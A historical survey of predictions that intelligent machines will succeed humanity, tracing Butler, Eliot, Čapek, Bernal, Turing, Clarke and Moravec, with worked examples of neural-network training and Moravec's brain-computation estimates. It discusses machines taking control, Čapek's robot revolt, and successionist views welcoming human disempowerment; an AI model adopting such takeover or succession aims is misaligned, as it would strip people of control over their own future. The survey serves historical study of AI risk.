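# Predictions that machine minds will succeed humanity, and how they have changed

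## What is being predicted, and three ways to make a machine mind

Since 1863, writers, roboticists and futurists have predicted that intelligent machines will replace humans as the most capable and powerful agents. Such a takeover is a succession, whether or not people survive it, and a successionist is someone who thinks succession by machines would be good, or at least acceptable. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published one of the best-known versions of the prediction in 1988. He expected engineers to design the robots' abilities module by module and to program their motives. The machines that arrived were neural networks, which learn their abilities from data. *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (Infobae, 2026, in Spanish) recounts a 2026 interview in which Moravec was still joking about how unlikely the success of neural networks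 had seemed.

Other forecasters pictured a third kind of machine, a copy of a human brain. The kind of machine forecasters chose could greatly affect their predictions about when succession might come, who would control the machines, and whether the machines would have anything human in them.

### Four claims

The prediction usually comes as a bundle. Project Syndicate's *Preventing an AI Apocalypse*, from 2018, opens with the view that machines will "outsmart humanity, take over the world, and kill us all", which is three forecasts in a row. With the judgement that successionists add, there are four claims to keep apart:

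1. Parity: machines will match human beings at intellectual work, or at all work.
2. Takeover: machines will end up with the power and the jobs that people now hold.
3. Disappearance: human beings will die out.
4. Approval: this would be a good outcome, or an acceptable one.

In the 1960s, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted only that machines would match human ability, without saying who would be in charge. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* quotes his prediction that by 1985 "machines will be capable of doing any work that a man can ...". Marvin Minsky, who ran the AI laboratory at MIT, went further in 1967, quipping that within ten years computers would not even keep us as pets.

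Parity also means different things to different people, so two forecasts that seem to conflict could both turn out right. Toby Ord, in an extract from *The Precipice* that Nautilus published, cites a 2016 survey in which leading AI researchers gave, on average, a 50 percent chance that by 2061 AI systems could do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Including cost in the definition brings in part of the takeover claim, because employers have a reason to replace workers with cheaper machines. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, leaves cost out and asks when a robot will understand its own existence, or that of humans, the way a six-year-old understands humans. His answer is "Not in my lifetime", the Los Angeles Times reported in *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026).

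Some people who build robots doubt that humanoids will replace most human workers by 2050. Thousands of engineers watched a debate on the question at a robotics conference in China. The vast majority voted no beforehand, and the majority grew after the arguments, according to Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?*. Kenneth Goldberg, a Berkeley roboticist who voted no, pointed out that robots can do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a person, but their hands remain far less dexterous. Because the vote covered only humanoids and one date, it is weak evidence about whether software will take over office work or government.

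Machines could also take over without humans disappearing. In 1999 Gary Chapman, in the Los Angeles Times article *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, described a future in which machines keep people as a kind of pet, for amusement or out of benevolence. Moravec foresaw a period of comfort for humanity under well-made laws, with machines as eager servants, though an entry in Elon University's archive of predictions includes the qualifier "at least for a while".

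The sharpest disagreement is over whether to welcome machines that succeed humanity, and no measurement of machine ability will settle it. Moravec wrote in 1987 of machines "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants" (quoted in Webb Wright's 2026 *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*). Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* treats the complete disempowerment of humans by AI as the danger that its whole series of posts is meant to help avert. Both accept that machines could end up in charge. Benjamin Kuipers, then head of computer science at the University of Texas at Austin, took a different position in Chapman's article. He called AI one of the half-dozen greatest scientific challenges, but added that knowing how to split atoms is no reason to build an arsenal that could destroy life.

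Even careful readers can confuse these claims. The Kirkus Reviews (1988) reviewer wrote of Moravec's *Mind Children* that "the robots won't take over" and that Moravec "opts for symbiosis". Yet the book describes the human race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny", a passage quoted at the start of *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* in The New Atlantis. The reviewer's reading is partly understandable, because Moravec also offered readers a kind of immortality through robotic copies of their minds. If a copy of a person counts as that person, humanity can lose its bodies without disappearing. So whether the disappearance claim is true of a given future can depend on the kind of machine in it.

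### Recognising a cup

Suppose a kitchen robot has to decide whether the object in front of its camera is a cup.

In a hand-written program, the knowledge comes from the programmer, who might define a cup as an object that has an open top and a handle and stands between 5 and 15 centimetres high. Any other programmer who knows the language can read and change that definition. If a robot running the program rejects paper cups, someone can fix the fault by deleting the handle requirement. Goals are also written as lines of code, so an inspector can find a rule against pouring boiling water near a child.

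Shakey, a mobile robot that the research institute SRI developed in the late 1960s, ran on a program of this type. As Moravec (1993) explains in *The Age of Robots*, the program expressed the robot's situation as sentences of symbolic logic, then worked out a series of actions to achieve the requested result, much as one proves a theorem. Producing those sentences from camera images was difficult. A camera records a grid of brightness values, which doesn't include facts such as "has an open top." Somebody has to write rules for finding the rim of a cup in those numbers, even when the cup is in shadow behind a kettle. By Moravec's account, pure reasoning programs of the early 1970s did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks.

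A neural network is a system of simple connected units whose behaviour depends on the numerical strengths of the connections, called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically, using data or rewards, until the network performs well. Brooks dates the first computational models of neurons to 1943 and the version recognisable in today's networks to 1960. In an earlier and rather sceptical text, Brooks wrote that neural networks are appealing because nobody has to work out all the details of the task. Robert Wright (2026), in an excerpt from *The God Test*, writes that AI was once dominated by "top-down" programs that manipulated sequences of symbols, whereas Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was convinced that a network's power would lie in its patterns of interconnection.

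A single unit with two inputs is enough to show what training does. One input measures how curved the side of the object looks and the other how clearly a handle shows. A photograph of a cup gives 1 for the curve and 0.5 for the handle, which is partly out of view. Let the weights start at 0.2 for the curve and 0.4 for the handle. The unit multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results:

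0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4

A person has labelled this photograph "cup", so the right answer is 1 and the unit has fallen short by 0.6. The training rule changes each weight by the error, times the input on that connection, times a step size that the engineers choose, in this case 0.5:

curve weight: 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.5

handle weight: 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.55

With the new weights, the same photograph scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.775, much closer to 1. The curve weight changed more because the curve input was larger and so had more influence on the score.

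The unit next receives a photograph of a soup tin, with 1 for the curve, 0 for the handle and the label "not a cup". It scores the tin 0.5, but the correct score is 0. The same rule lowers the curve weight to 0.25 and leaves the handle weight unchanged. Over the two photographs, the handle weight has risen from 0.4 to 0.55 and the curve weight only from 0.2 to 0.25, and no programmer chose either new value. But the cup photograph's score has also fallen, to 0.525, because both objects share the curve weight. This is why training takes many examples and many passes, and why a correction in one place can disturb something elsewhere.

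The inputs to a real network are brightness values, rather than features such as "curve" and "handle" supplied by a person. Several layers of units lie between these inputs and the answer, and a procedure called backpropagation calculates how each weight contributed to the error. Whatever serves as "handle" forms during training, spread over many weights that may also help the network recognise teapots. The knowledge came from the people who took and labelled the photographs, though none of them wrote a rule. Anyone with the file can read the weights, but hardly anyone can tell what a particular one is for. An engineer who wants the network to accept paper cups therefore adds pictures of paper cups, trains it again and checks what else has changed.

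Large language models, the networks behind ChatGPT and similar systems, learn from text by the same kind of adjustment. People then reinforce the responses they like and penalise the others. These models are opaque too. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that "our inability to understand models' internal mechanisms" prevents developers from ruling out dangerous behaviour (quoted in Mother Jones' *Creating baby geniuses to thwart the AI threat?*, 2026).

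A brain emulation, also called an em or an upload, is a computer model of a particular person's scanned brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. It can recognise a cup because the person could. The person learned about cups as a small child, with a visual system already shaped by evolution, and the scan copies the result. As in a trained network, the knowledge is stored in the strengths of connections, but here those strengths come from scanning one person's brain. The engineers need to know how neurons work, but not how the person recognises a cup. They could ask the emulation what a cup is and get a sensible reply, but to edit its idea of a cup directly, they would need an understanding of the brain that no one has. Moravec's version was meant for travel. Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* describes a software copy of someone's consciousness that travels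 at the speed of light to a mechanical body on another planet.

Comparisons between computers and brains do not always imply emulation. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec sets roboticists the task of programming general-purpose computers to match the human brain, and a program can match what a brain does without copying anyone's brain. In 1993 he judged direct imitation of nervous systems to be very slow, partly because examining a working brain in detail is so tedious, though he allowed that new instruments might change this.

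### What each kind of machine would lead one to expect

A reader can guess much of a forecast just from the kind of machine the forecaster had in mind. The table lists these guesses, using "compute" to mean the amount of calculation available.

| | Hand-written program | Trained neural network | Brain emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must invent first | An account of intelligence explicit enough to type in | A training method that keeps working at large scale, with the data and compute to feed it | A fine enough scanner, an accurate model of neurons, and the compute to run it |
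| Who sets the motives | Programmers, line by line | Makers influence them through data and reward, without writing them | Nobody: the scanned person already has them |
| What the machine inherits from humans | The facts and goals that programmers chose to write down | Patterns in human text, images and behaviour, including unwelcome ones | One person's memories, skills and character |
| How fast people can copy and improve it | Copying is quick; improvement waits for insight, and could then come suddenly if the program can rewrite itself | Copying is quick once training ends; improvement takes further training, which costs compute and time | Copying is quick; faster chips speed up the mind, but a better design waits on brain science |

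The row on invention reflects a real dispute. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, identified the main obstacle as programmers' inability to write the right program rather than the machines' lack of power, as Infobae recounts. Anyone who believed that could not predict a date from a chart of computer speeds, since nobody can predict when an insight will come. Such a chart is at least relevant to a network or an emulation. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, formed his view as a student in the 1980s, when he read about a debate between the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that humans have an inbuilt capacity for language, and the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought most of it learnt. LeCun decided that Chomsky could not be right. "Intelligence really is about learning", he told the Financial Times in January 2026, in an interview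 that Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* quotes.

All three kinds of machine are files, so they are about equally easy to copy. They differ in how easily they can be improved, which depends partly on whether anyone, including the machine, understands the design well enough to change it on purpose.

These expectations still have to be tested against the record, and some forecasters, such as Moravec, do not fit them. The robots in *The Age of Robots* combine written programs that control the robot with modules for recognising and grasping objects, which are produced by learning programs on supercomputers. His second generation of robots, which he placed between 2010 and 2020, would go on learning in the home through "conditioning" programs that make successful behaviour more likely. He expected the interactions among these programs to be "far too entangled to anticipate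 accurately", and he thought the conditioning might eventually block an entire written program that kept giving bad results. People now have a similar problem with trained networks. Yet in his 1999 book *Robot* he was confident that every nuance of a robot's motivation is "a design choice", a passage that the philosopher Nick Bostrom cited on a mailing list in February 1999.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: FAQ Additions*, replied to Bostrom that goals could and would arise on their own, and that this had probably not occurred to Moravec. *Re: Robots in Social Positions*, another post from that year, argued more generally that nothing that can learn can have an irrevocable moral code. According to the post, a robot fit for the real world needs perception that learns, and if that perception warps badly enough, the robot could carry out any sequence of movements, whatever its written rules forbid.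 If this is right, a mixed design like Moravec's loses the security of written motives as soon as any part that supplies their input begins to learn.

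## Machines as the next step in evolution: from Samuel Butler to Arthur C. Clarke

The first people to predict that machines would succeed humanity had never seen a computer. They thought evolution had moved from minerals to plants to animals, and would move next to machines, which humans would build. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed on 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler asked what sort of creature would follow man "in the supremacy of the earth", and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

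Butler was an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, later a novelist, who had recently read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Darwin's theory of natural selection requires that offspring differ a little from their parents, that these differences pass to the next generation, and that conditions lead some individuals to leave more offspring than others. Darwin's American colleague Asa Gray had applied the idea to boats in 1860, as Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin recount in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their history of self-reproducing machines. In his example, a new rudder is a variation, and as old boats wear out or sink, people keep using the best sort for each purpose. Boats don't reproduce, but Gray added that their variations would be passed down as they are in cattle "if boats could engender".

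### Butler's mechanical kingdom

Butler began by observing that machinery had advanced rapidly from the lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, an enormous steamship of the day, while animals and plants had hardly changed. He replaced natural selection with "subservience to the use of man", meaning that people keep the machines that serve them and let the rest die out. His evidence resembled a naturalist's. The knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe had once been a broad, flat foot that kept the heat off the table, and it had shrunk to a stub, like an organ an animal no longer needs. Watches had descended from bulky medieval clocks and might one day drive clocks to extinction.

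Butler brought intelligence into this argument at only one point, when he wrote that people were giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would be to them what intellect had been to the human race. A steam engine's governor, which cuts the steam when the engine runs too fast, regulates itself in this sense, but nobody would call it a mind. Butler did not explain how self-regulation would grow into intellect.

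Butler predicted that people would be to the machines what the horse and the dog are to people, and probably better off than in their "present wild state". The machines would be kind because they would need human beings to feed, repair and above all build them. Butler allowed that this need might end if machines developed reproductive organs of their own, and thought people would be delighted to help, since "our infatuated race" would like nothing better than a fertile union between two steam engines. Then he called for "war to the death" against every machine, and added that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun.

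Selection alone does not explain Butler's conclusion that machines will come to rule people. If people keep only the machines that are useful to them, one would expect useful machines, much as a breeder who keeps the tamest dogs gets tame dogs. Butler's argument also relies on dependence. He saw more people every day spending their whole lives tending and improving machinery, and he reasoned that someone who cannot do without a thing has to serve it. This is largely a claim about human behaviour, and it could come true even of steam engines because it doesn't require machines to want power or to think.

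### The Book of the Machines

Butler later recalled, in a preface to *Erewhon*, that he wrote the letter before any other part of the novel. Three chapters of *Erewhon*, published in 1872, present a treatise on machines by a scholar of an imaginary country. The treatise is more carefully reasoned than the letter.

The scholar begins with a time when the earth was a hot ball with a cooling crust. An observer who knew no physical science would have wrongly denied that consciousness could ever arise there. The scholar argues that later machines could likewise become far more conscious than present ones, just as later animals became far more conscious than molluscs. For the sake of argument, he supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years. Machines have made their great strides in only the last thousand, and the world might last another twenty million. He fears none of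 the existing machines, only "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different".

He also answers readers who say that machines merely act mechanically. He points out that a potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the window. If that counts as a little consciousness, the more advanced machines may have the beginnings of it too. If it doesn't, conscious humans descended from things that had no consciousness, and conscious machines could likewise descend from machines that had none. The argument works well against anyone who thinks a machine mind is impossible in principle, but it gives no reason to expect one in any particular century.

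Butler gave up the idea that a machine must copy itself to reproduce. According to Taylor and Dorin, he pointed to plants that need bees to breed and to ant colonies in which only some members reproduce. He argued that a factory's machines already produce other machines collectively, with people in the role of the bees. People take part because they benefit from it, and Butler now thought of the machines as parasites on the human preference for material over spiritual interests.

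Butler's view of the machines' character had changed as well. In 1863 he described them as free of jealousy, avarice and ambition, with minds "in a state of perpetual calm". In 1872 the scholar doubted that people could ever safely rely on "the moral sense of any machine". Nothing in steam technology explains the difference. Butler had no account of what produced a machine's character, so he could give his machines any character he liked.

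In between, Butler had tried a third idea in an 1865 article, *Lucubratio Ebria*, which treated machines as extra limbs of the human body and so as part of human evolution: "We are children of the plough, the spade, and the ship". Commentators still disagree about whether he meant these texts to support Darwin or to criticise him, so none of them can safely be read as his settled forecast.

Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, a contemporary of Butler's and later a founder of modern economics, described to a Cambridge discussion club how a machine might come to think. His imaginary machine had a brain made of wheels. Whenever two wheels turned together, the machine joined them with a light band, which tightened with each repetition until one wheel's movement would set off the other's. The tension of the bands, which no designer sets, plays the same role as the weights in a neural network. Marshall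 supposed that such machines might build others like themselves with small accidental differences, and that natural selection among them could favour cooperation, sympathy and moral character. But he was trying to explain the mind rather than forecast the future, and the talk was not published until 1994.

The novelist George Eliot took up the theme in 1879, in a chapter called *Shadows of the Coming Race*. Her narrator expects self-repairing, self-reproducing machines to put unskilled people out of work first, then the most learned, until humanity dies out. Unlike the machines in *Erewhon*, these never become conscious. They carry on something like human discussion in silence, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". Both writers expected machines to prevail, but whether those machines were conscious would matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to welcome the outcome.

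### Robots of flesh, people of metal

In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", the robots that succeed humanity are biological rather than metal. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin's 2018 survey of this literature, describes them as human-looking workers that a factory assembles from biochemical components. Their makers leave out feelings and the ability to reproduce as superfluous. Robots do most of the work in the factory, but the formula for the robots' living material is secret, and the managers keep the founder's written copy in a safe.

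One of the factory's scientists gives some robots the capacity for pain and irritability, and they come to despise their masters and revolt. Once the robots have surrounded the factory, the people inside realise that the formula is the only thing they can bargain with, because without it the robots will wear out and leave no successors. Čapek is much more definite than Butler about where machines' hostile motives come from and what might restrain them. The robots' resentment results from a change the scientist made deliberately, without intending that result. Humans can restrain the robots by controlling their reproduction, but only while the formula stays secret.

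J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer, imagined human beings turning themselves into the next species. His 1929 essay, *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, responded to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's speculations on biotechnology, according to Literary Hub's *Early Visions of Transhumanism Were… Wild*. The essay opens with a warning that applies to most writers in this tradition: "There are two futures, the future of desire and the future of fate", and human reason has never learnt to separate them.

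Bernal expected people to replace more and more of the body with synthetic parts and to move into space, living in hollow globes about ten miles across. He thought the two changes would help each other. Someone who had replaced most of their body would need less oxygen and wet food, and so would be better suited to space than an ordinary person. The globes would build more globes and compete for sunlight and asteroid material, which would push them to spread to other stars. He expected artificial life to stay "ancillary to human activity", with people not letting it evolve freely except in experiments. Because the original person continues as machinery is added, rather than being copied as in brain emulation, the question of who sets the machine's motives hardly comes up.

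Bernal gave his scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance of occurring", without a date. He called mechanical man "more in the true tradition of a further evolution" than normal man, but granted that producing him departed from evolution's long-established methods. Both claims can be true if "evolution" means only a general direction of progress, but then the word no longer explains what drives the change. In Bernal's scheme, people drive it by choosing to alter themselves, and he saw distaste for mechanisation as the main obstacle. He also thought humanity might divide into two species, one mechanised and one living more simply.

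Stories in American magazines then addressed the question of how machines would reproduce, which Butler had left unresolved. In S. Fowler Wright's *Automata* (1929) and John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), machines design their own offspring, so they can deliberately improve each generation. Campbell's machines wish humanity no harm. Invaders from another solar system destroy the human race, and the last two people console themselves that "the children of men still live".

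Taylor and Dorin sort these visions by their consequences. In the largest group, machines displace humanity as the dominant intelligent species. The second group concerns the evolution of the human body, which may decay because machines do everything, as in E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), or gain new powers by absorbing machinery, as in Bernal. The third concerns daily life, with people as the machines' servants or well-kept dependants. Butler appears in all three groups. Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English, and they acknowledge that the works they found may be biased towards dystopia because the writers were mostly young white men. Their survey is therefore better evidence of how early these ideas appeared than of how many people held them.

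### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing, the English mathematician whose work underlies the modern computer, had actual machines to program. His mother said he was fond of *Erewhon*. In 1950 he proposed the imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He also asked how to program a computer to play it well.

Turing (1950) guessed that a billion binary digits of storage would be enough. He was producing about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would write

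60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 ≈ 1.1 billion digits,

which would just about do it "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted something quicker. An adult mind, he reasoned, is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. So the engineers could write a program for a child's mind, which he hoped would contain "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then teach it.

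Turing proposed using evolution as a method of engineering. The experimenter would build a child machine, see how well it learned, then change it and try again. Turing compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, the changes to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He expected this to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause does not have to wait for a random mutation to fix it.

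The teaching would use rewards and punishments. A reward signal makes the events that led up to it more likely to happen again, and a punishment signal makes them less likely. Turing added that this presupposes no feelings in the machine. He also saw that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil can receive at most one bit of information per signal. Picking out one action from 1,024 by yes or no alone takes ten signals, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a whole poem would take many more. He therefore wanted a second channel for orders in some symbolic language, and suggested possibly building in a system of logic as well. If the machine held that everything the teacher says is true, the order "Do your homework now" would make it start its homework. Such a machine is part hand-written program and part learner, like Moravec's robots decades later.

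Turing noted that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He presented this as part of his reply to people who held that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do, not as a danger. He also thought that learned behaviour would never be completely certain, because if it were, the machine could not unlearn it. He had little evidence, having taught one such machine a few things by a method he considered too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

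A year later, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) supposed that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. He expected intellectuals to fear for their jobs, probably wrongly, since there would be plenty of work in trying to understand what the machines were saying. The machines would not die, and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*.

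Not dying and talking to one another would explain how machines become cleverer than people, but Turing did not say why cleverer machines would end up in charge, or what they would want. In another broadcast that year, he imagined people keeping them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and thought that even then the human species would feel humbled. He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. Readers have long disagreed about how much he was joking, and some think the intellectuals were his real target.

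Even so, the talk is important evidence on whether the kind of machine people imagined shaped their predictions. Turing expected a machine that learns, whose inner workings its teacher does not understand, and he still predicted that machines would take over. So that forecast was never limited to people who pictured hand-written programs.

### Clarke and the tool that succeeds its maker

Arthur C. Clarke, the British science fiction writer, gave the evolutionary argument its best-known modern form in *Machina Ex Deux* (Playboy, 1961). He began with apes that picked up sticks and stones about a million years ago. Tool use favoured animals that walked upright and had skilful hands, and made huge canine teeth unnecessary. It eventually produced *Homo sapiens*, and the apemen who had first used tools died out. Clarke wrote that it would be more accurate to say that "tools invented man", an idea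 close to Butler's children of the plough. He then predicted that "the tool we have invented is our successor."

Clarke knew this was new and called it a "twist in the plot". Prehistory has no example of a tool that replaced its user altogether. Stone tools changed which apemen had surviving children, and the successors were those apemen's own descendants. That pattern suggests something like Bernal's future, in which people change along with their machinery. Clarke needed other reasons to predict that machines would replace people.

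Clarke pointed to machines that could already learn by experience, and to others that had found proofs of theorems that surprised their builders. He also quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who argued that people might be able to understand any machine in principle but do so too late, because the machine works so much faster that human criticism "may be ineffective until a time long after it is relevant". Wiener's argument doesn't depend on a comparison with apes, and it applies even to machines less intelligent than their makers. Clarke thought a machine that could pass Turing's test was decades away, "but not centuries", and doubted that any human being would ever be able to explain in detail how to build one.

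Clarke was more definite when he spoke to the BBC at the 1964 World's Fair in New York. He said that the computers of the day were "complete morons", but that this would not be true "in another generation", and that mechanical evolution would run thousands of times faster than organic evolution. TechRadar's *We should regard it as a privilege to be stepping stones* (2026) takes its title from his verdict on this process. He reasoned that modern humans had superseded the Neanderthals, "and we presume we're an improvement". That makes him a successionist in this report's terms, though the word "presume" leaves room for doubt about whether the successor is better. In the same interview he predicted that apes, dolphins and whales would become useful servants.

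By 1968 Clarke had added a mechanism to his prediction. He wrote in *The Mind Of The Machine*, published in Playboy that year, that machines past a certain level would rapidly improve themselves, in generations that might last only a few months. He took this idea partly from the statistician I. J. Good. Good had remarked that playing with fire once helped humanity "keep the other animals at bay", and Clarke replied that this time "we may be the 'other animals'". He also quoted Minsky on whether people could keep control of such machines, "assuming that we would want to", and complained that hardly anyone studying the social effects of computers had faced the question.

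### What evolution explained, and what it left out

Taylor and Dorin found that most of the writers they surveyed thought the rise of intelligent machines inevitable, and the comparison with evolution helps to explain why. Evolution had already produced minds without anyone understanding how minds work. Someone who accepted that could expect more minds to appear without knowing how to build one, and could see the unintelligent machines of the present as early ancestors of intelligent ones. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that machine intelligence is impossible, but it is a much weaker reason to expect machines to take over, since most lines of descent never led to a species that rules over others.

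Butler and Clarke both based their predictions on how much faster machines change than animals do. To estimate a date, they would also have needed to know how far a steam engine or a 1960s computer was from a mind, and nobody knew that. So Butler could call the outcome "simply a question of time" without saying how much time.

The largest gap in the analogy with evolution concerned motives. Natural selection favours creatures that look after their own survival and reproduction. Butler's machines survive by being useful to people, which should favour quite different traits, and Turing's survive by satisfying an experimenter. Selection would favour the same traits in machines as in nature only if machines reproduced and competed for themselves, as Marshall imagined. A modern version of the argument, which has its own critics, rests on competition among AI systems and their makers.

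Each author's view of what people could do about machines succeeding humanity depended on the kind of machine he imagined. Butler and Bernal thought that humans could probably keep control only by giving up technology. Of the authors surveyed, only Čapek seriously considered controlling how the machines reproduce. He could do so because his robots needed a substance that only one document explained how to make.

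## Moravec's robot children

Butler and Clarke could not say when machines would succeed humanity, because nobody knew how far the machines of their time were from having a mind. Moravec tried to measure that distance, starting from a robot that could barely cross a room. By the 1990s he was predicting that robots would do every human job by about 2040, pay for humanity's retirement and eventually take its place.

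The robot was the Stanford Cart, which carried a television camera and was controlled remotely by a large computer. Platt's *Superhumanism*, a 1995 Wired profile, gives Moravec's own account of how it worked. The program compared several pictures of the same scene, taken from different positions, to estimate how far away things were. It used statistics to remove false matches, planned a path around the obstacles, and then calculated how to turn the motors and wheels. By 1979 the cart reached its goal three times out of four, but it took five hours to travel 90 feet, or about 11 minutes a metre. It spent most of that time standing still while the computer processed the pictures.

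Moravec blamed the computer, which performed about a million operations a second. John McCarthy, his thesis adviser and the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, disagreed. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy wrote in many essays that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theory. McCarthy jokingly put the shortage at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If McCarthy was right, no one could predict when human-level AI would arrive. Moravec thought that with enough computation people could find the right programs by trial and error, so the date would depend mainly on the cost of computation.

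Moravec's later robots gave some support to both his view and McCarthy's. The next machines were ten times faster and ten times more accurate, but they still failed suddenly, driving into a wall while "sure" that the way was clear. In 1984 Moravec replaced the cameras with $10 ultrasonic range finders and had the program map the space around the robot instead of the objects in it. To his surprise, the new robot navigated reliably and fairly quickly. Robotics computers were no faster in 1984 than in 1979, so the improvement came from a better method, as McCarthy might have expected, though that method was far from a theory of intelligence.

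Moravec said in Scientific American in 1999 what would prove him wrong. If robots one day had as much computing power as a whole brain and still could not acquire some animal or human skill, he wrote, scientists would have to look for an ability that brains have and computers lack, though he saw no evidence of one.

### From the retina to the brain

In the mid-1980s Moravec looked for a part of the nervous system that does a job he also knew how to program. He chose the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Besides sensing light, it detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, roughly ten times a second in each. From his work on robot vision, he knew that an efficient program needs about 100 operations to detect one edge or movement. The retina's job therefore costs

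1,000,000 regions × 10 detections a second × 100 operations = 10⁹ operations a second.

For *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled the retina estimate up to a whole brain. By his own account, he did this by counting neurons and arrived at 10¹³ operations a second, which means treating the brain as 10,000 retinas. The neuron counts he published a decade later give a lower figure. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998) puts the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which implies 10¹² operations a second.

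By then he had stopped counting neurons and was comparing sizes. The retina's image-processing circuitry weighs about 0.02 grams and the brain about 1,500 grams, so

1,500 ÷ 0.02 = 75,000

75,000 × 10⁹ = 7.5 × 10¹³, or roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second.

Moravec defended the change in a published exchange with critics, which the economist Robin Hanson opened in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). Moravec argued that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same amount of the body's resources. He therefore expected evolution to maximise computation per cubic centimetre, regardless of the number of cells. Brain neurons also tend to be much larger than retinal ones, so counting cells would underestimate the brain's computing power.

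Anders Sandberg, another of the commentators, doubted that the retina was a fair sample of the brain. The retina has to be flat, but the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more in the same volume. He based his own estimate on about 10⁸ columns of cortical neurons with 10¹⁴ links between them. At 100 signals a second on each link and one operation per signal, the brain would need 10¹⁶ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that what counts is the final result of a computation, "not the fuss in doing it". He granted that his figure for the brain might be too high, because vision is so important that evolution may have refined the retina more than other tissue. It might also be too low, because the retina must be thin enough for light to pass through, and tissue without that limit may do better.

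Moravec also checked his estimate for the brain against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 operations to examine each position, so Deep Blue was doing the equivalent of 3.2 × 10¹² operations a second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the two evenly matched, as they nearly were. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, and a different guess would have led him from the same match to a different estimate for the brain.

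Large errors in the estimate do not move the forecast date very far. If the price of computation halves every year, a hundredfold error moves the date by less than seven years, because seven halvings make computation 128 times cheaper. If each halving takes two years, the same error moves the date by about 13 years. Sandberg's objection, if correct, would delay Moravec's machines by about a decade, but McCarthy's could delay them indefinitely.

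### Dates for three different things

Moravec took his prices from a chart of about 150 computers and calculators going back to 1900. The amount of computation a given sum could buy had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. In 1999 he judged that a typical personal computer was about a million times too weak to do a brain's work. A million is about twenty doublings, which would take 20 years at the 1990s pace, 30 years at the 1980s pace and 40 years at the earlier pace. Moravec wrote that it would take 30 or 40 years "at the present pace", a more cautious estimate than his figures for the 1990s implied.

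He had made several forecasts before this one. The table is based on his 2004 account, with calendar years calculated where he gave only a number of years.

| Time of forecast | Operations a second needed | Machine he had in mind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, built with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
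| Late 1970s | 10¹², not yet revised | A supercomputer, if AI received as much effort as the weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
| 1988, *Mind Children* | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1999, *Robot* | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The first two forecasts depended on a government or laboratory paying for the machine. When nobody did, Moravec asked instead when the necessary computing power would be cheap enough for ordinary buyers. In 1998 he explained that the best supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the power of a human brain, but nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to make "one ersatz-human" when real humans were plentiful and cheap. A machine that thinks like a person makes economic sense only if it costs less than a person, and he set that price at about $1,000.

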